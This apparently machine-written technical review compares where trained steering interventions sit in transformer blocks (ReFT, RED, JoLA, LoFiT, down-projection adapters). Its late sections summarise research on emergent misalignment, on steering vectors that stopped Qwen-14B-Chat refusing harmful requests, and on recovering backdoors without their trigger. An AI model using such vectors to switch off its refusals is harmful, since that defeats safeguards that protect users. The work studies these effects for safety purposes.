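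One result in Adila and colleagues' own paper also suggests that the intervention site isn't what makes the difference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions and measured how often a judge preferred its replies to those of GPT-4 Turbo. With the same rank and an adapter at every layer, ReFT won 10.96% of comparisons and the linear block adapter won 11.00%, with standard errors of about half a percentage point. Full fine-tuning won 11.49%.

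None of these experiments trains the same adapter at both the MLP output and the block output. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not separate the effect of the site from the effect of steering every layer. A clean test would be easy in a standard block, where a change has the same effect whether it is added before or after m and r are summed. One could keep everything else fixed and vary only whether the adapter reads m, r, their sum, or both separately.

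### Training weights and adapters together

Adila and colleagues tried something close to the last option. Changing W_d changes the MLP output m but cannot rescale r, and a linear block adapter can only act on the sum r + m. Training W_d and the adapter together lets the model weight r and m separately.

LoRA and the adapter initially learned nearly the same directions, which wasted most of the extra capacity. The researchers therefore forced the adapter to write only in directions perpendicular to LoRA's. They tested the combination on three tasks in each of three models. It beat every alternative in three of the nine cases, by at most 0.6 points, tied for first in two, and trailed in four. Reading r and m separately may be useful, but these results are too close to show it.

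### One trained vector per layer

The paper also includes a version that trains one constant vector for each block. The next table compares it with a rank-one adapter and two methods for attention heads. LoFiT trains a fixed vector for each head it steers, and JoLA can also scale a head's output. The figures are again average differences from full fine-tuning.

| Model | Constant vector | Rank-one adapter | LoFiT | JoLA |
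|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −7.3 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 | −9.2 | −8.9 |

A constant vector does not depend on the activations, so training it at the MLP output would give the same result as training it at the block output, provided that in Gemma it is added after the norm that follows the MLP. The results in the first column therefore apply to both locations.

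Letting the change depend on the activation helped by up to 3.2 points in three of the models and made no real difference in Llama-3.2-1B. In all four models, the rank-eight adapters from the earlier table came even closer to fine-tuning or slightly surpassed it. So reading the activation matters, but these experiments only test interventions that read it after the block.

The constant vector's lead over the attention methods in Llama-3.1-8B comes mostly from one test. On WinoGrande, the constant vector scored 86.6%, while LoFiT scored 48.7% and JoLA 50.3%, about what guessing would give. On the other five tests, the vector averaged about 2 points below full fine-tuning, and LoFiT and JoLA averaged about 3 points below. Adila and colleagues also applied LoFiT to every attention head, although it normally selects a subset.

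### RED trains the MLP output directly

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, trained an intervention that does act on the MLP output. Their method, RED, replaces m in every layer with

s ⊙ m + b

where s and b are trained vectors. It starts with s at one and b at zero, so that at first nothing changes. Llama-2-7B needs only 262,144 trained numbers, about one for every 25,700 weights.

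| Model and test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, language understanding | 88.5 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, restaurant descriptions (BLEU) | 65.6 | 68.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, replies preferred to a reference | 80.9% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that steering the MLP output can cover at most 70% of what fine-tuning does. Wu and colleagues also tested RED without each of its two vectors on three language-understanding tasks. The full method averaged 82.4, compared with 81.1 without the scaling vector s and 70.0 without the constant vector b. Most of the benefit came from b, which would have the same effect if it were added to the sum of r and m, before RoBERTa's Norm, instead of to m alone. At most, the 1.3 points from scaling could depend on the site.

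*ReFT* compares its method with RED at almost equal numbers of trained parameters. With RoBERTa, the two were within 0.2 points of each other on average. With Llama-2-7B, 85.6% of ReFT's replies were preferred, against 81.7% for RED. This comes closest to comparing trained interventions at the two sites, but the methods differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the site. ReFT acted on four layers and a few prompt tokens, and it could mix information from all entries of the activation. RED acted on every layer and token and scaled each entry separately. *ReFT* also took the RED scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the method.

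### JoLA and training with 200 examples

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), however, found that trained edits worked best on attention heads. In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, they compared these with edits to bias terms, MLP layers and hidden states. Editing several kinds of component together often made results worse.

Their method, JoLA, changes the output z of an attention head to

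(1 + g_m s) ⊙ z + g_a b

where s and b are trained vectors, and g_m and g_a are gates between 0 and 1. Training includes a penalty on open gates, so most of them close and only the heads that help keep their edits. As with RED, the added vector contributed more than the scaling did.

Lai and colleagues trained on only 200 examples per task. On eight common-sense tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 53.7% without training, 70.6% with JoLA, 66.6% with LoRA, 66.0% with ReFT, 56.2% with LoFiT and 46.2% with RED. RED scored below the untrained model, although it had matched full fine-tuning in its own paper.

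Adila and colleagues also ran three of these tests, using versions of the same Llama model and far more training data. The table compares results on two of them, with the number of training examples in the column headings. It leaves out BoolQ, a true-or-false test, because only Adila and colleagues' prompts appear to have included the passage that contains the answer.

| Method | WinoGrande, 200 | WinoGrande, 9,250 | ARC-Challenge, 200 | ARC-Challenge, 1,120 |
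|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoLA | 58.3% | 50.3% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| LoFiT | 56.1% | 48.7% | 57.1% | 73.8% |
| ReFT | 55.4% | 82.1% | 66.4% | 77.9% |
| LoRA | 54.0% | 88.8% | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| Constant vector per block | – | 86.6% | – | 80.0% |

JoLA comes first in both tests with 200 examples, and LoRA comes first with the full training sets. The amount of data plausibly explains this change on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where JoLA already did well with 200 examples and gained little from more, while the other methods caught up. A method that edits few components is less able to fit chance patterns in a small training set. Consistent with this, when Wu and colleagues extended RED to also edit the queries, keys and values of the attention sublayers, average scores rose, but mostly on tasks with plenty of training data.

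The amount of training data does not explain the WinoGrande results as easily. JoLA scored lower with 46 times as many examples, although Lai and colleagues had found that its accuracy on this test rose steadily between 100 and 1,000 examples. Something probably went wrong when Adila and colleagues trained JoLA, and the same may be true of LoFiT. Their low WinoGrande scores are therefore weak evidence of how much steering attention can achieve.

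Lai and colleagues may in turn have understated the other methods' performance. They ran each baseline with five different settings and reported the average, whereas Adila and colleagues used separate questions to pick the best of five learning rates. RED's learning rates ranged from 0.00005 to 0.06, so some runs may have damaged the model. On BoolQ, RED scored 9.7%, below both guessing and the untrained model's 42.0%, which suggests that the model had often stopped answering in the required format.

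Each paper's own method does best under conditions that suit it, so the papers do not establish a general ranking of sites. Someone with a few hundred examples has some reason to try attention heads first, but a small training set doesn't rule out the residual stream. In the ReFT paper, Llama-2-7B trained on only 1,000 examples won 81.9% of comparisons, slightly more than RED did with the full set.

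### Gemma's resistance to steering before the MLP

LoFiT and JoLA change attention outputs, so the change passes through the MLP in the same block. Adila points out in the blog post *pre MLP steering* that examples in a prompt also change the MLP's input through attention. The examples can affect a later token only through attention, so within one block they shift the attention output by some vector. Adding that vector without the examples would give the same block output.

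Adila then tested how well different models respond to changes at this point, comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version on WinoGrande questions. One layer at a time, Adila moved the base model's attention output towards the fine-tuned model's and checked whether the next-word probabilities moved the same way. In Llama they did at many layers, especially in the middle of the network. In Gemma, changing the attention output had almost no effect after the first layer, but changing the MLP output had an effect in the middle layers, mainly at the tokens that give the answer.

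Adila concludes that something inside Gemma's MLPs blocks the signal but does not identify what. Adila first suspected the activation function φ, which is GELU in Gemma and SiLU in Llama. But the two factors that multiply the change in the steering formula, φ′(g) ⊙ u and φ(g), had similar sizes in both models.

A change δ in the attention output enters the residual stream directly as well as feeding into the MLP. If the MLP's output stayed the same, the block output would still change by δ, just as if δ had been added after the MLP. An unresponsive MLP therefore cannot be the explanation, because the MLP would have to cancel δ to block the change. Patrawala and colleagues did find that MLP outputs tend to oppose the attention output just before them, but they found this in both Llama 3 and Gemma.

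Another possible explanation is that the test used different vectors at the two sites. The fine-tuned attention output contains only what attention writes in that layer. The fine-tuned MLP output also reflects the new MLP weights and everything earlier layers changed in the MLP's input. If fine-tuning barely altered Gemma's attention outputs, copying them would have little effect. Adding the same vector before and after the MLP would distinguish between these explanations.

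The results for trained vectors also suggest that the resistance is not general. In Gemma-3-1B, LoFiT's vectors in the attention heads came within 4.5 points of full fine-tuning, about as close as the constant vectors after each block did.

### Rank-one adapters on the down-projection

An adapter can also read the hidden activation a, before the down-projection turns it into the MLP output. A rank-one LoRA on the down-projection replaces W_d with W_d + b cᵀ, so the MLP output changes by

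(c · a) b

A rank-one update b cᵀ to the MLP's down-projection W_d adds (c · a) b to the MLP output m = W_d a, where a is the hidden activation. The vector b is fixed and its strength depends on a, as in a ROME edit. This update can do everything that a rank-one adapter at the MLP output can. If the adapter adds (q · m) b, setting c = W_dᵀ q gives the same result, because q · m = (W_dᵀ q) · a. The adapter cannot reproduce every such update, because W_d discards part of a. One can likewise store RED's scaling of m in W_d, but an adapter that reads the residual stream r needs extra code whenever the model runs.

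Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used an adapter of this kind in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful text, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The researchers produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one adapter on the down-projection of one middle layer. During training, the vector b changed direction sharply around the time the broader misbehaviour appeared.

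The down-projection is a convenient site because b goes straight into the residual stream and c · a is a single number for each token. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained nine such adapters in the same model and used these numbers to work out what each adapter did. Six contributed to misalignment in general, and two mainly to bad advice in the subject of the training data. They also computed a difference-of-means direction from one misaligned model. Ablating it greatly reduced misalignment in models they had fine-tuned on different data or with larger adapters.

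This is good evidence that one direction in the residual stream can produce a broad change in behaviour. It does not show that the chosen MLP is special, since training can fit such an adapter at many layers. Adding b to the stream at a constant strength would test whether the dependence on the hidden activation matters.

### Vectors trained as an MLP bias

Most trained interventions need examples of the desired output. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for behaviours that nobody had specified. They added a trainable bias θ to the MLP output of an early layer and kept its length fixed at R. Gradient descent then adjusted θ to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is to maximize

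Σ |z(θ) − z(0)|²

where z is the later activation and the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. The idea is that a small push with a large effect downstream may switch on something the model has already learned. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and a person then reads what the model writes with each one.

Training a vector on a single prompt was often enough to change the model's behaviour. In Qwen-1.8B, one vector trained on one arithmetic problem made the model reason step by step, which raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. In Qwen-14B-Chat, several vectors trained on one harmful request stopped the model from refusing it, and some also stopped it from refusing other requests. Mack and Turner also recovered backdoors, hidden behaviours that they had trained into a small model, without using the trigger that normally activates them.

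The Qwen models use the standard block, so training θ in the residual stream just after that MLP would have given the same results as training it as the MLP bias. Mack and Turner also used the method to train low-rank adapters on the MLP's output weights. The adapters' output depends on the hidden activation, so no fixed vector in the residual stream could replace them.
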